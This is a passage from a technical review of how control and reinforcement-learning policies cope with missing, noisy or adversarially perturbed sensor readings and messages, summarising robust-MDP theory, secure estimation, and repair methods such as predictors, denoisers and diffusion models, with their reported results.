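*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) also objects that filling each gap with one value treats guesses as observations. For a predictor trained on complete data, the paper recommends filling the gaps in many plausible ways and averaging the predictions, which is optimal if the data are missing at random. With a control policy, averaging the actions can fail. If the policy turns left for half of the fillings and right for the other half, the average is straight ahead, which hits the obstacle in either case. Some policies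 come with a network that estimates the penalty for each action. Averaging those estimates instead gives 50 for each turn and 10 for stopping, so the robot correctly stops. Even this method undervalues slowing down for a second look, because each estimate assumes that the robot knows where the obstacle is.

### When one number is enough

In one important class of problems, the best guess is all the controller needs. Add an action u to the one-variable system from the previous section:

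x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Suppose the aim is to keep x near zero and the cost is x² at the next step. If the history gives x a mean of m and a variance of P, the expected cost is

(a·m + u)² + a²P + q.

Only the first term depends on the action, so the best action is u = −a·m whether P is 0.01 or 100, although greater uncertainty raises the cost.

The result extends to many steps, and to costs that also include the square of the action. The expected future cost remains a quadratic function of the state. In a linear system, an action shifts the state by a known amount, so it doesn't affect the accuracy of later estimates. The controller can therefore treat the mean as if it were the true state, a property called certainty equivalence. If the noise is Gaussian, a Kalman filter computes the mean exactly. The controller that Soleymani and colleagues derived for stale readings is an example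 of certainty equivalence.

The property can fail under a different cost. Suppose a robot should stop as close to a wall as possible, with a cost of 1 for each 10 cm of unused space and 100 for a collision. If the error in its distance estimate is Gaussian, the best safety margin is 6.5 cm for a standard deviation of 2 cm and 49 cm for a standard deviation of 20 cm. A reconstructed distance of 1.9 m could come with either standard deviation, so a policy that receives only that distance cannot choose the right margin.

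Even when the aim is only to predict an average, putting a single guess into a curved function causes an error. A vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s² from speed v needs v²/2 metres to stop. If the estimated speed is 2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the mean speed gives a stopping distance of 2 m, but the average stopping distance is 2.125 m. Le Morvan and colleagues proved general bounds on this error. For one missing value, it lies between half the variance times the function's smallest curvature and half the variance times its largest. A single guess is therefore nearly as good as the full distribution if the function is almost straight or the guess is almost certain. The bounds require a smooth function, so they don't cover a policy that switches abruptly from passing on the left to passing on the right.

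Nonlinear systems are harder still, because actions can affect what the policy later learns about the state. For example, a robot can get more readings before it reaches an obstacle by slowing down, but a policy that receives only the mean has no reason to do this.

### Planning for the worst case

The obstacle calculation needs a probability for each side, but an attacker who chooses the false reading need not follow any fixed probabilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, therefore plan for the worst reading the attacker could send. Their state-adversarial MDP is an ordinary MDP plus, for each state s, a set B(s) of the states the attacker can make the policy see. In state s, the attacker picks a false state ν(s) from B(s) and the policy chooses its action for ν(s), but the next state depends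 on that action and the true state s. The attacker never changes the world directly, whereas in the older theory of robust MDPs the worst case concerns how the world responds to an action. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against overlooking this difference.

For a fixed policy π, the total reward V(s) under the worst attacker satisfies

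V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where p gives the transition probabilities and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeated application of this formula converges to the right values. The reason is that the attacker faces an ordinary MDP of its own, in which its actions are the false states and its reward is the policy's loss. For a policy without memory, this also limits the harm that reconstruction errors can do: if every reconstruction lies within B(s), the policy earns at least V(s) on average.

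Finding the best policy is harder, as a small example from the paper shows. Three states form a ring, and at each step the policy either stays or moves to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a policy that always makes the right choice earns 100 in total. An attacker who can show the policy any state shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The same policy then always chooses wrongly and earns nothing. A policy that picks either action with equal probability earns 50 on average with or without the attacker, because its behaviour does not depend on the observation.

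This example proves two of the paper's theorems. One is that, unlike in an ordinary MDP, there may be no deterministic policy that does at least as well as a given random policy from every state. Always moving earns about 33 from every state, while always staying earns 0 from state 1 and 100 from states 2 and 3. Every other deterministic policy depends on the observation and earns nothing, so no deterministic policy does as well as the coin toss from every state. The other theorem is that there may be no policy that is best from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy has to stay whatever it sees, and it then earns nothing from state 1.

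Both theorems assume a policy without memory, and memory would change the result. A policy given its starting state could track its position by counting its moves, and would earn the full 100 without using the observations. Without that information, it could still choose once at random to move zero, one or two times and then stay, which earns about 66 from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues left policies that use their history to future work.

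A further theorem limits the damage. The reward that a policy loses to the worst attacker is at most

α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in the true state and in a false one. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The maximum covers every state s and every ŝ in B(s), and α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward in one step. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, while no policy can earn more than 100. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless the action probabilities differ by less than about half a percent.

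In practice, it is useful as a training target. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the policy's action across B(s). In their experiments, B(s) contained small perturbations, such as changes of up to 1/255 in the brightness of each pixel in Atari games. The table compares ordinary training with one version of this penalty, using average scores and the strongest attack reported for each policy.

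| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Penalty, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 1,235 | 56 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 4,620 | 4,487 | 914 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid (walking robot) | 5,271 | 6,401 | 884 | 4,690 |

Caution lowered the score without an attack by 12 percent in Freeway and 3 percent in Walker2d. In Humanoid, the penalty raised the score even without an attack, perhaps because it also stabilized a difficult training problem. The losses are modest because the perturbations are small. When an attacker can replace a reading outright, B(s) contains every state, and the attacker can show the same false state at every step. No policy without memory can then do better than one that ignores the sensor.

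### How many false sensors an estimator can correct

If only some of the sensors are under attack, the readings from the others may be enough to recover the exact state. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out when this is possible for a linear system with known dynamics, no noise and p sensors. An attacker controls a fixed set of up to q sensors and can make them report anything. The estimator does not know which sensors these are.

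Suppose four range finders measure the distance to the same wall. Two report 1.9 m and two report 9.0 m. If an attacker may control two sensors, either pair could be false, and no method can tell which from these readings alone. If the attacker controls at most one sensor, at least three readings will match, and those must be correct. Four sensors are therefore enough to correct one false sensor but not two.

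The general condition for recovering the state when q sensors are attacked is that any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation period. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, the attacker can falsify q of them when the first state is true and the other q when the second is true, making the readings identical. The number of attacked sensors that can be corrected is therefore always less than half the total, p. The maximum is ⌈p/2 − 1⌉, which is one for three or four sensors and two for five or six.

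This condition requires redundancy, but the sensors need not all measure the same quantity. Two states that differ only in speed will soon differ in position too, so position sensors can expose a false speed reading. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems reach the maximum after as many steps as they have state variables, and that waiting longer does not help. Real machines can easily be exceptions. If only one of ten sensors measures the oil temperature, and the temperature affects nothing that the other nine measure, a false temperature reading cannot be corrected.

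*Linear system security* (2017) measures redundancy by a security index, the smallest number of sensors an attacker must corrupt to escape detection. Its example system has seven sensors and an index of five, but corrupting only three can prevent correction. With three or four corrupted sensors, the estimator can detect the attack but cannot always determine the true state. When it cannot, a reconstruction is a guess between states that the evidence cannot distinguish, and stopping may be the better response.

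*Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) derives the same limit for an attacker who switches between sensors, as long as the number under attack at any one time stays within that limit. The assumption of no noise matters more. With a perfect model and no noise, an estimator that knew the state before the attack could predict it forever without sensors. In practice, noise and model errors make those predictions less accurate over time, so the system needs redundant sensors during the attack.

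Recovering the state can also take a lot of computation. The best method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings, which is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues instead find the state that minimises the total size of the disagreements with the sensors, which a computer can do quickly. For several readings of one distance, the answer is their median. This method corrects q sensors only if, for any two states, every group of q sensors accounts for less than half of the total difference in readings. The same kind of limit applies to majority voting over messages between agents.

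### Reconstructions built on earlier reconstructions

During a long outage, each reconstruction becomes the starting point for the next, and errors in the model accumulate. Let the model's prediction be wrong by at most Δ when it starts from the true state, and let the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most K per step. If the error after n steps is e(n), then

e(n+1) ≤ K·e(n) + Δ, and so e(n) ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

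*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proved this bound for random as well as deterministic systems, measuring the error as a distance between the predicted and true state distributions. With Δ = 0.01 and K = 1.1, the sum after 20 steps is (1.1²⁰ − 1)/0.1 = 57.3, so the error can reach 0.01 × 57.3, or about 0.57.

| Growth factor K | Largest error after 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
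|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 4.43 |

These are worst cases, in which every step's error pushes in the same direction. A model that always underestimates wheel slip would produce such errors. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is exact for deterministic linear dynamics. If the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total after 20 steps at K = 1.1 would have a standard deviation of only about 0.15.

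However, the bound assumes that the one-step error stays below Δ in every state. A learned model is accurate mainly in states like those in its training data, and its accumulated errors can carry the predictions away from those states, so real outages can be worse than the table suggests. A single accurate reading ends the accumulation, unless the error is already large enough to cause lock-out. With K = 1.1 and a gate 0.5 wide on either side of the prediction, lock-out could happen after 19 steps.

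A belief should become wider as an outage continues, so that the policy can account for the growing uncertainty. In the method of Wang and colleagues, a neural network predicts the next mean and variance of the belief from the previous mean and the last action, but not the previous variance. If all the sensors are out, the variance therefore contains no record of how long the outage has lasted. In an unstable system like the one in the previous section, the correct variance keeps growing, so a policy that receives such a belief may be overconfident in a long outage even though its input includes a variance.

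### Gaps in the training data

A theorem in *Active Feature Acquisition with Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) gives reconstruction an exponential advantage over filtering, but it concerns incomplete training data for active feature acquisition, not the live control of a machine. In this task, a system chooses measurements one at a time within a budget and then predicts a label, much as a doctor orders tests before making a diagnosis. The paper studies the case where the training records have gaps, because nobody ordered every test for every patient, but every test is available once the system is in use.

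Their example is a choice between a shortcut and a two-step plan. The label is 0 or 1 and the budget is 2. Measurements 1, 2 and 3 cost 1 each, and measurement 1 shows which of the other two equals the label. Measurement 4 is the shortcut, which costs 2 and matches the label three times out of four. The best plan is to take measurement 1 and then the one it identifies, which gives the right label every time. But in a training record where that second measurement is missing, measurement 1 appears worthless because the system can only guess the label.

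The paper compares three ways of learning from such records:

- **Aliasing** ignores the pattern of gaps and averages over all records. If each measurement is missing with probability p, the two-step plan appears to be right with probability 1 − p/2. Once p exceeds one half, this is below the shortcut's 75 percent and the system chooses the shortcut. More data does not correct the mistake.
- **Filtering** learns separate values for each pattern of gaps. Since nothing is missing when the system is in use, only the values learned from complete records count. With d measurements, a record is complete with probability (1 − p)ᵈ.
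- **Generative restoration** learns how the measurements depend on each other from every record that contains the ones it needs, and uses the result to fill the gaps. With a budget of b and a cost of at least 1 each, it never needs more than b measurements at once, and a record contains those with probability at least (1 − p)ᵇ.

The theorem gives a number of training records that is enough to come within a chosen distance of the best policy, at a chosen confidence level. This number is proportional to 1/(1 − p)ᵈ for filtering and 1/(1 − p)ᵇ for restoration, where p is the fraction of values missing, d is the number of measurements and b is the budget. The other factors are the same for both methods and include a term that grows exponentially with the budget. With ten measurements, a budget of 2 and 60 percent of values missing, 1/(1 − p)ᵈ is about 9,500 and 1/(1 − p)ᵇ is about 6. A separate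 proof shows that exponential growth in d is unavoidable for filtering, because it can learn only from complete records.

This is consistent with the argument that a reconstruction adds no information, because restoration gains its advantage by using the incomplete records that filtering throws away. The theorem assumes that each measurement goes missing independently, with the same probability and regardless of its value, which is not true of readings that a gate rejects.

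Rezvan and colleagues confirmed the predicted pattern in simulations of the shortcut problem. As the number of measurements grew, filtering needed more records, while the number restoration needed stayed about the same. They then tested six acquisition methods on eight datasets, five of them real, with up to 70 percent of the training values removed. Restoration often recovered part of the lost performance, but in some cases it did worse than training on the incomplete records. They attribute this to gaps sometimes removing redundant or noisy measurements, which makes the problem easier. The restoration model in these tests used each record's correct label to fill in the missing values, but a policy controlling a robot has no such label for its current situation.

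## Simulated experiments on repairing one agent's observations

In a simulator, researchers know the true state at every step and can corrupt a policy's observations in a controlled way, repair them, and measure how much of the lost reward the repair recovers. Most of these experiments use Atari video games, where the policy receives images, or robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where it receives joint angles and speeds. The MuJoCo robots, which earn reward mainly by moving forward, include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and the Humanoid.

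### Predicting the current frame

An early defence replaced attacked game images with predicted ones. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame from the last few frames and actions. The policy then runs on both the received frame x and the predicted frame x̂, and the detector adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities:

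D = Σₐ |π(a | x) − π(a | x̂)|.

If D exceeds a threshold, the policy acts on the predicted frame. Suppose the policy would move a paddle up with a probability of 90 percent on the predicted frame and 20 percent on the received one, and would otherwise move it down. The probabilities of moving up and of moving down each differ by 0.7 between the frames, so D is 1.4 out of a possible 2, a strong sign of an attack.

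The detector compares actions, so it doesn't flag image changes that don't affect the policy's actions. But it can raise a false alarm when something unexpected really happens, such as an enemy appearing at the edge of the screen.

The predictor may receive attacked frames from earlier steps. Lin and colleagues expected this to do little harm, because the attacker designs each perturbation to mislead the policy's network, not the predictor. Their argument depends on their stated assumption that the attacker does not know about the defence.

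The experiments used policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games, in Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game, the predictor learned from a million frames of play. The three attacks were a single step in the most damaging direction (FGSM), a series of smaller steps (BIM), and an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner. Each attack could change a pixel by at most 0.003 of the brightness range.

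To measure detection, they attacked a random half of the frames and counted only attacks that changed the policy's action, which suits a detector like theirs that compares actions. In all five games, their detector compared well with three others that examine one frame at a time. They then varied the share of attacked frames from none to all. Policies that acted on predicted frames still earned good rewards when a large share of the frames was attacked, but taking a random action after each alarm did not work well. In Pong, detection improved as the predictor's error fell, so they expected the method to suit games and controlled indoor robots better than open environments, where the next image is hard to predict.

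### Detecting first, then denoising

Xiong and colleagues used separate networks to detect attacks and to denoise observations. Both are recurrent autoencoders, which compress a sequence of observations into a short random code and expand it again. The detector raises an alarm when its output differs from its input by more than a threshold. They set this threshold to miss almost no attacks, then reduced false alarms as far as they could.

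They used four attacks, each of which struck only when the policy expected little future reward, for example when a robot was about to fall:

- The **opposite attack** pushes the action as far as possible from the one the policy would have chosen.
- The **Q-function attack** looks for the action with the lowest estimated future reward (the Q-function is the network that makes this estimate).
- The **optimal attack** uses a second policy, trained to choose damaging perturbations.
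- The **enchanting attack** plans a harmful sequence of actions and steers the policy towards it.

The denoiser was trained only on the opposite and Q-function attacks, because these can run on recorded data. The table gives the lowest average reward over the four attacks for policies trained with TD3 and PPO, two common algorithms. The no-attack columns show the reward with the defence running.

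| Robot | TD3, no attack | TD3, attacked, no defence | TD3, attacked, defended | PPO, no attack | PPO, attacked, no defence | PPO, attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,506 | 267 | 2,219 | 3,201 | 217 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d | 4,712 | 187 | 4,005 | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,935 | 1,017 | 8,174 | 7,634 | 274 | 3,765 |
| Ant | 5,804 | −893 | 2,137 | 5,538 | −351 | 1,042 |
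| Humanoid | 5,438 | 420 | 4,042 | 4,429 | 396 | 1,695 |

The defence always helped, but the reward under the worst attack ranged from 19 percent of the unattacked level (Ant with PPO) to 91 percent (HalfCheetah with TD3). Some differences may be due to chance. For instance, the defended PPO policy for Walker2d received a reward of 4,737 under the Q-function attack, more than it received with no attack.

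On clean inputs, the defended policies kept between 91 and 100 percent of their original reward. The detectors correctly classified at least 95 percent of clean observations, so the worst could raise up to five false alarms per hundred. A false alarm here only replaces a good reading with an estimate that is usually close to it, whereas rejecting that many good readings outright might do more harm.

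Under attack, most detectors missed fewer than 4 percent of the corrupted observations. The denoiser's average error was similar for the attacks it was trained on and the two it was not. Xiong and colleagues proved that, if the policy responds smoothly to its input, the reward lost is at most a constant times the denoiser's largest error. The proof builds on the loose bound for the state-adversarial decision process, so the constant is very large. Xiong and colleagues never ran the denoiser without the detector, or the detector with something simpler in place of the denoiser, so the experiments do not show how much each part contributes to the reward.

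They also compared their defence with ATLA, the method from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, which trains the policy against an attacker that learns at the same time. Across the ten combinations of robot and algorithm, the detector and denoiser earned more reward than ATLA in nine when there was no attack, six when averaged over the four attacks, and five under the worst attack, so repair has its clearest advantage when attacks are rare.

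### Filling gaps from a belief

Missing readings are easier to handle than forged ones because it is clear which values are missing. In belief-imputation PPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, a network predicts the mean μ̃ and covariance Σ̃ of the new state. The method then corrects this prediction with the readings x that arrived, using μ = μ̃ + F(x − μ̃), and passes the result to the policy. The matrix F depends on Σ̃ and the sensor noise, and it gives no weight to missing readings.

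A reading of one variable can also correct the estimate of another whose reading is missing. Suppose the predicted position and speed of a joint each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a covariance of 0.8. If an exact position reading is 0.5 above the prediction, the estimate of the missing speed rises by 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight MuJoCo tasks with added noise, where each reading went missing with a probability of up to 30 percent. Hold-last-value, one of their comparisons, worked about as well as the others when nothing was missing but poorly as more readings disappeared, even though the gaps were short. If each reading has an independent 30 percent chance of going missing, the value in use is three or more steps old only 2.7 percent of the time. Joint speeds can change a lot within a step or two, so even a slightly old value may mislead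 the policy.

Predicting each missing value from the previous completed state worked better than holding, and recurrent policies worked better still. Belief imputation performed best overall, even though the recurrent policies had trained for ten times as many steps. No method performed well on the inverted double pendulum, two linked rods balanced on a moving cart, when many readings were missing. Wang and colleagues suggested that every reading matters in such a compact system. Its instability may also contribute, since errors grow quickly while readings are missing.

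Part of belief imputation's advantage is unrelated to gaps, however. With complete, clean observations, it scored 4,156 on HalfCheetah and ordinary PPO scored 1,549, probably because learning to predict the next state also helped the policy learn. On two other tasks, ordinary PPO scored slightly higher. The drop in hold-last-value's score as gaps became more common is therefore better evidence against holding than how far it scored below belief imputation. Belief imputation also took 5.1 seconds per episode, compared with 2.7 for the simple predictor and the recurrent policies.

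### Denoising with diffusion models

More recent repair methods use diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. These models learn to predict the random noise added to clean data. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) applies this idea to robot states. Its policies come from offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data, so training cannot include a live attacker.

For a clean state s and random noise ε, the noised state at level i is

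sⁱ = √ᾱᵢ · s + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ε,

where ᾱᵢ falls below 1 as the noise increases. A network estimates ε from the noised state, the last action and the last few repaired states. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the clean state. With s = 1, ᾱᵢ = 0.96 and ε = 0.5, the noised value is 0.98 + 0.10 = 1.08. If the network estimates the noise as 0.4, the repaired value is (1.08 − 0.08)/0.98, or 1.02.

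In use, DMBP treats the received state as noisy and removes the noise in small steps. It does this 50 times with different random draws and gives the policy the average. Averaging makes the estimate less variable but can blend two possible states into one that could not occur.

#### Limiting the build-up of errors

Each repaired state is used to repair the next, so errors can compound. Ordinary training makes this worse because the network is trained with true past states but has to use its own estimates once deployed. Yang and Xu instead train it on M consecutive states. The network repairs the first using the true past, and each later one using its own earlier repairs. The loss sums the squared errors in the estimated noise over all M states, so the network learns to repair states from a slightly wrong history.

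In tests of different values of M on Hopper, repairs drifted far from the true states with M = 1, which is ordinary training, and the drift grew worse as training went on. Performance changed little once M reached 6. The first state of each episode was assumed to be known exactly, which gives the chain of repairs a better start than a real robot might have.

#### Filling in dead sensors

When some components of the state are missing altogether, DMBP borrows a technique from image inpainting:

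1. Fill the missing components with random noise.
2. Add noise to the working sensors' readings to match the current noise level.
3. Remove one step of noise from the missing components and combine them with the noised readings.
4. Add a step of noise to the combined state and denoise it again, several times, so that the two parts fit together.
5. Move to the next lower noise level and repeat, until no noise remains.

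#### Results

The table shows scores with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.10 on every component. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Diffusion QL is an ordinary offline algorithm, while RORL additionally trains the policy to respond smoothly to small perturbations. The "mixed" data come from the whole learning history of a partly trained policy.

| Robot and training data | Diffusion QL, clean | Noisy | Repaired | RORL, clean | Noisy | Repaired |
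|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 3.3 | 39.8 | 108.5 | 3.7 | 32.8 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 47.7 | 30.1 | 45.6 | 66.7 | 43.5 | 61.9 |
| Hopper, expert | 104.9 | 24.0 | 56.1 | 110.4 | 24.1 | 37.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 | 103.1 | 85.9 | 103.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 109.6 | 93.3 | 109.1 | 104.8 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 93.1 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.4 |

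Repair recovered most of the lost performance with mixed data, but often less than half with expert data. This is probably because experts rarely stumble, so once noise knocks the robot off balance, both the policy and the repair network face states they hardly saw in training.

A smooth policy such as RORL benefits less from repair and can perform worse with it. In one attack, the attacker tries 20 random perturbations and keeps the one with the lowest estimated future reward. When the policy uses repair, the attacker makes this choice after denoising. Under this attack, RORL trained on expert data for Hopper scored 79.8 without repair and 59.4 with it, although both scores varied widely between runs. Twenty random tries are a weak search, so even the good results are limited evidence of protection against a determined attacker.

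The dead-sensor test removed between one and five observation components, out of 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other two robots. With mixed data, the policies using repaired observations scored almost as well as with every sensor working. DMBP has no detector and alters every observation, but the main results don't include a score for the repair on clean inputs, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the repair lowers scores on them.

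#### Offsets, filtered states and corrupted training data

Three papers from 2025 address weaknesses of this approach. *DMBP* tests noise that changes at every step, but a badly calibrated sensor may add the same error each time. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) tests a version of DMBP that first subtracts a forecast of this constant error and then denoises. According to the paper, DMBP performs poorly in this setting if it is simply added on, because it relies on a true initial state. Users also have to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and amount of noise.

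*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaDiff, a method for observations that are already noisy in training. If a diffusion model treats such observations as clean, it learns to reproduce their noise. CaDiff instead assumes that each observation already contains a certain number of steps of noise, and removes those steps as well as the ones it adds. If it assumes three steps and adds five, it removes eight.

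CaDiff then compresses the denoised observation into a "causal state", which keeps only what is needed to predict the reward and the next state. In six simulated robot tasks, it earned at least 14.18 percent more reward than the methods it was compared with, and denoising the observations helped much more than denoising the rewards. In its mathematical model, a noisy observation arrives at every step and none goes missing, so the result has little bearing on whether to repair or reject a reading.

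DMBP removes noise only while the policy is in use and assumes clean training data, as *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes. *ADG* addresses datasets in which states, actions and rewards may all contain errors. Diffusion models tend to overfit noisy samples, so training one directly on such a dataset could preserve the errors it should remove. The method therefore restores the dataset before the policy learns from it, using a form of diffusion meant for corrupted data. Deleting suspect records would be simpler, but it would waste whatever was correct in them, as filtering did in the theorem of Rezvan and colleagues.

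### Acting on several possible states

All the repairs so far give the policy one estimate of the state, sometimes with a variance. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep a set M of states that could be true and choose the action whose worst outcome over the set is best:

a = argmaxₐ min over m in M of Q(m, a),

where Q(m, a) is the estimated future reward of action a in state m. They call M a belief, but it contains no probabilities. In the corridor example, where an obstacle blocks the left or the right half, each turn has a worst case of −100 and stopping has −10, so the robot stops. It would do the same if the obstacle were on the left with a probability of 99 percent, when passing on the right costs only 1 on average. This caution makes more sense against an attacker.

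The set of possible true states shrinks as the agent moves. Suppose an attacker can shift a position reading by up to 0.5. If the reading is 4.0, the true position is between 3.5 and 4.5. After the agent moves 0.5 to the right, it must be between 4.0 and 5.0. If the next reading is 5.2, the position must also be between 4.7 and 5.7, which leaves 4.7 to 5.0. An attacker who wants to keep the agent uncertain therefore has to make successive readings consistent.

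Finding the exact set of possible states requires too much computation for most problems, so Sun and Zheng approximate it in two ways. For low-dimensional states, a recurrent network uses the history to produce 30 possible states. For game images, a diffusion model adds a little noise to the received frame and then removes it, producing four cleaned versions. In both cases, they also train the policy with the worst-case rule, so it learns under the same uncertainty it will face in use.

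#### Results

In the test of the first version, the agent moved through a simulated room of 10 by 10 units. Its reward was 200 for reaching gold, −50 for reaching a bomb and −1 for each step. An attacker could shift its reported position by up to 0.5 units, the length of one step. Under the attack that lowered ordinary DQN's reward the most, DQN averaged −53 and the new method averaged 176.

The image experiments used Pong and Freeway, with pixel changes of up to 15/255. Policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty, which had worked well against changes of 1/255, scored −20 or worse in Pong and 0 in Freeway. The diffusion version scored at least 19.3 in Pong and 28.6 in Freeway, compared with 21 and 34 for an ordinary policy without an attack. It was trained only against changes of 1/255, so the strength of the attack did not have to be known in advance.

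On clean frames, it scored 19.9 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway, which is 5 and 15 percent lower than the ordinary policy. Pessimism may explain part of the loss. The received state can be up to ε from the true one, and the worst state in the set can be up to ε from the received one, so the policy may prepare for a state as much as 2ε from the true one.

The diffusion version was also slow. It ran at 6.6 frames per second in Pong on a single graphics card, while the games in Lin and colleagues' tests required 15 decisions per second. A faster diffusion model raised the speed to 93 frames per second but lost about a point in Pong under the strongest attack.

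#### One repaired state or several

Sun and Zheng also tested parts of the method separately. The "worst case only" version draws possible states at random from all those within the attacker's reach. The "one repaired state" version gives a single estimate of the state to an ordinary DQN policy.

| Test | Worst case only | One repaired state | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, shifts up to 0.5 | −71 | 46 | 176 |
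| Pong, changes up to 15/255 | −21 | 18.8 | 19.3 |

In Pong, a single repaired frame gave nearly all of the improvement, and the remaining half a point is smaller than the variation between episodes. An attack that changes each pixel slightly produces images the game could never show. For example, the white bar in Pong always has the same brightness, so any variation in it must be noise. Usually only one real frame is close to the attacked one, so the policy loses little by receiving only that frame.

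In the room, a shifted position is just as plausible as the true one, so several states remain possible. The full method did far better there than the version that estimates a single state. However, only the full method retrains the policy, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of considering several states.

Sun and Zheng acknowledged that an attack on images could also change what they show, for example by moving the ball in Pong, and that a defence would then need the history as well as diffusion. Attackers have since adopted diffusion models too, as in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

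The method also depends on clean training. When the attacker corrupted observations during training, the reward in the room fell from 163 to 102 in tests without an attack, and from 176 to 56 in tests with the same attack as before. Freeway scores fell much less, usually by one or two points. Even in these tests, the networks that estimated the true state had learned from 30 clean episodes.

### What the repairs had to beat

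An experiment should compare reconstruction with both rejection and doing nothing to show that reconstruction is worth the extra effort. Few of these studies made both comparisons.

| Study | When observations were corrupted | Rejection or hold-last-value tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | a random share of frames | rejection followed by a random action |
| Xiong and colleagues | when the policy expected little reward | neither |
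| Wang and colleagues | up to 30% of readings missing at random | hold-last-value |
| Yang and Xu, noise and attacks | every step | neither |
| Yang and Xu, dead sensors | every step after the first | rejection, with zeros in the gaps |
| Sun and Zheng | every step | neither |

The missing comparison with holding the last clean frame matters most when attacks are intermittent. If an attacker targets half the frames at random and the detector is perfect, the last clean frame is on average two decisions old whenever the current one is bad. At 15 decisions per second, that is 0.13 seconds, and many game images barely change in that time, so holding the last clean frame might have come close to Lin and colleagues' predictor. With 90 percent of frames under attack, the average age would be 0.67 seconds, and prediction should have a clear advantage. A random action is a much weaker baseline at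 either rate.

When every observation is corrupted, rejection leaves the policy with nothing to act on and no clean value to hold. Leaving rejection out of the comparison is then more reasonable, but a policy that ignores its input is still a useful benchmark. Sun and Zheng's results happen to include one, because a competing method, WocaR-DQN, responded to large attacks in Freeway by always moving forward, which earned 21.6 points. Their own method earned 28.6, a much smaller gain over WocaR-DQN than over an ordinary policy, which earned 0.

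Replacing a dead sensor's readings with zeros is a weak form of rejection, and repeating its first reading for the rest of the episode would be little better for a joint that keeps moving. A policy trained with masked sensors, like the plasma policies, would be a stronger baseline to compare with DMBP.

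## Experiments on messages between cooperating agents

Agents in a team can send each other messages about places the recipient's sensors do not reach. In Food Collector, a simulated task, each agent must find food of its own colour but can see only a short distance. When an agent comes across another agent's food, it sends that agent the location.

The attacks on single agents in the last section mostly changed every reading by a small amount. An attacker who controls one sender can instead replace that sender's whole message, but the other senders' messages stay intact, so the receiver can compare the false message with them and with its own observations. Messages are harder to check than sensor readings, though, because the most useful ones are often those the receiver could not have predicted. A filter can often predict a joint's angle from its last few values, but nothing in the receiver's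 own history shows where a teammate has just found food.

### Comparing messages from neighbours

Agents that are close together see some of the same things, so their messages should partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues base their weights on this overlap. Each agent compresses its observation into a short list of numbers, each with a standard deviation, and sends the list to its neighbours. A Gaussian process, a probability model for quantities that vary from place to place, uses the agents' relative positions to predict how closely their numbers should correlate. The receiver then compares three explanations for each message:

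- **Truth:** the message agrees with the others as closely as the agents' positions predict.
- **Plausible lie:** the message describes a scene that could exist but has nothing to do with the sender's surroundings.
- **Implausible lie:** the message could contain anything, including values that no real scene would produce.

The receiver considers these explanations for the whole group at once. If at most one of six agents is lying, there are 13 combinations: either all six are truthful, or one tells one of the two types of lie. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination. A sender's weight is the total probability of the combinations in which it is truthful, and the policy multiplies the sender's message by this weight.

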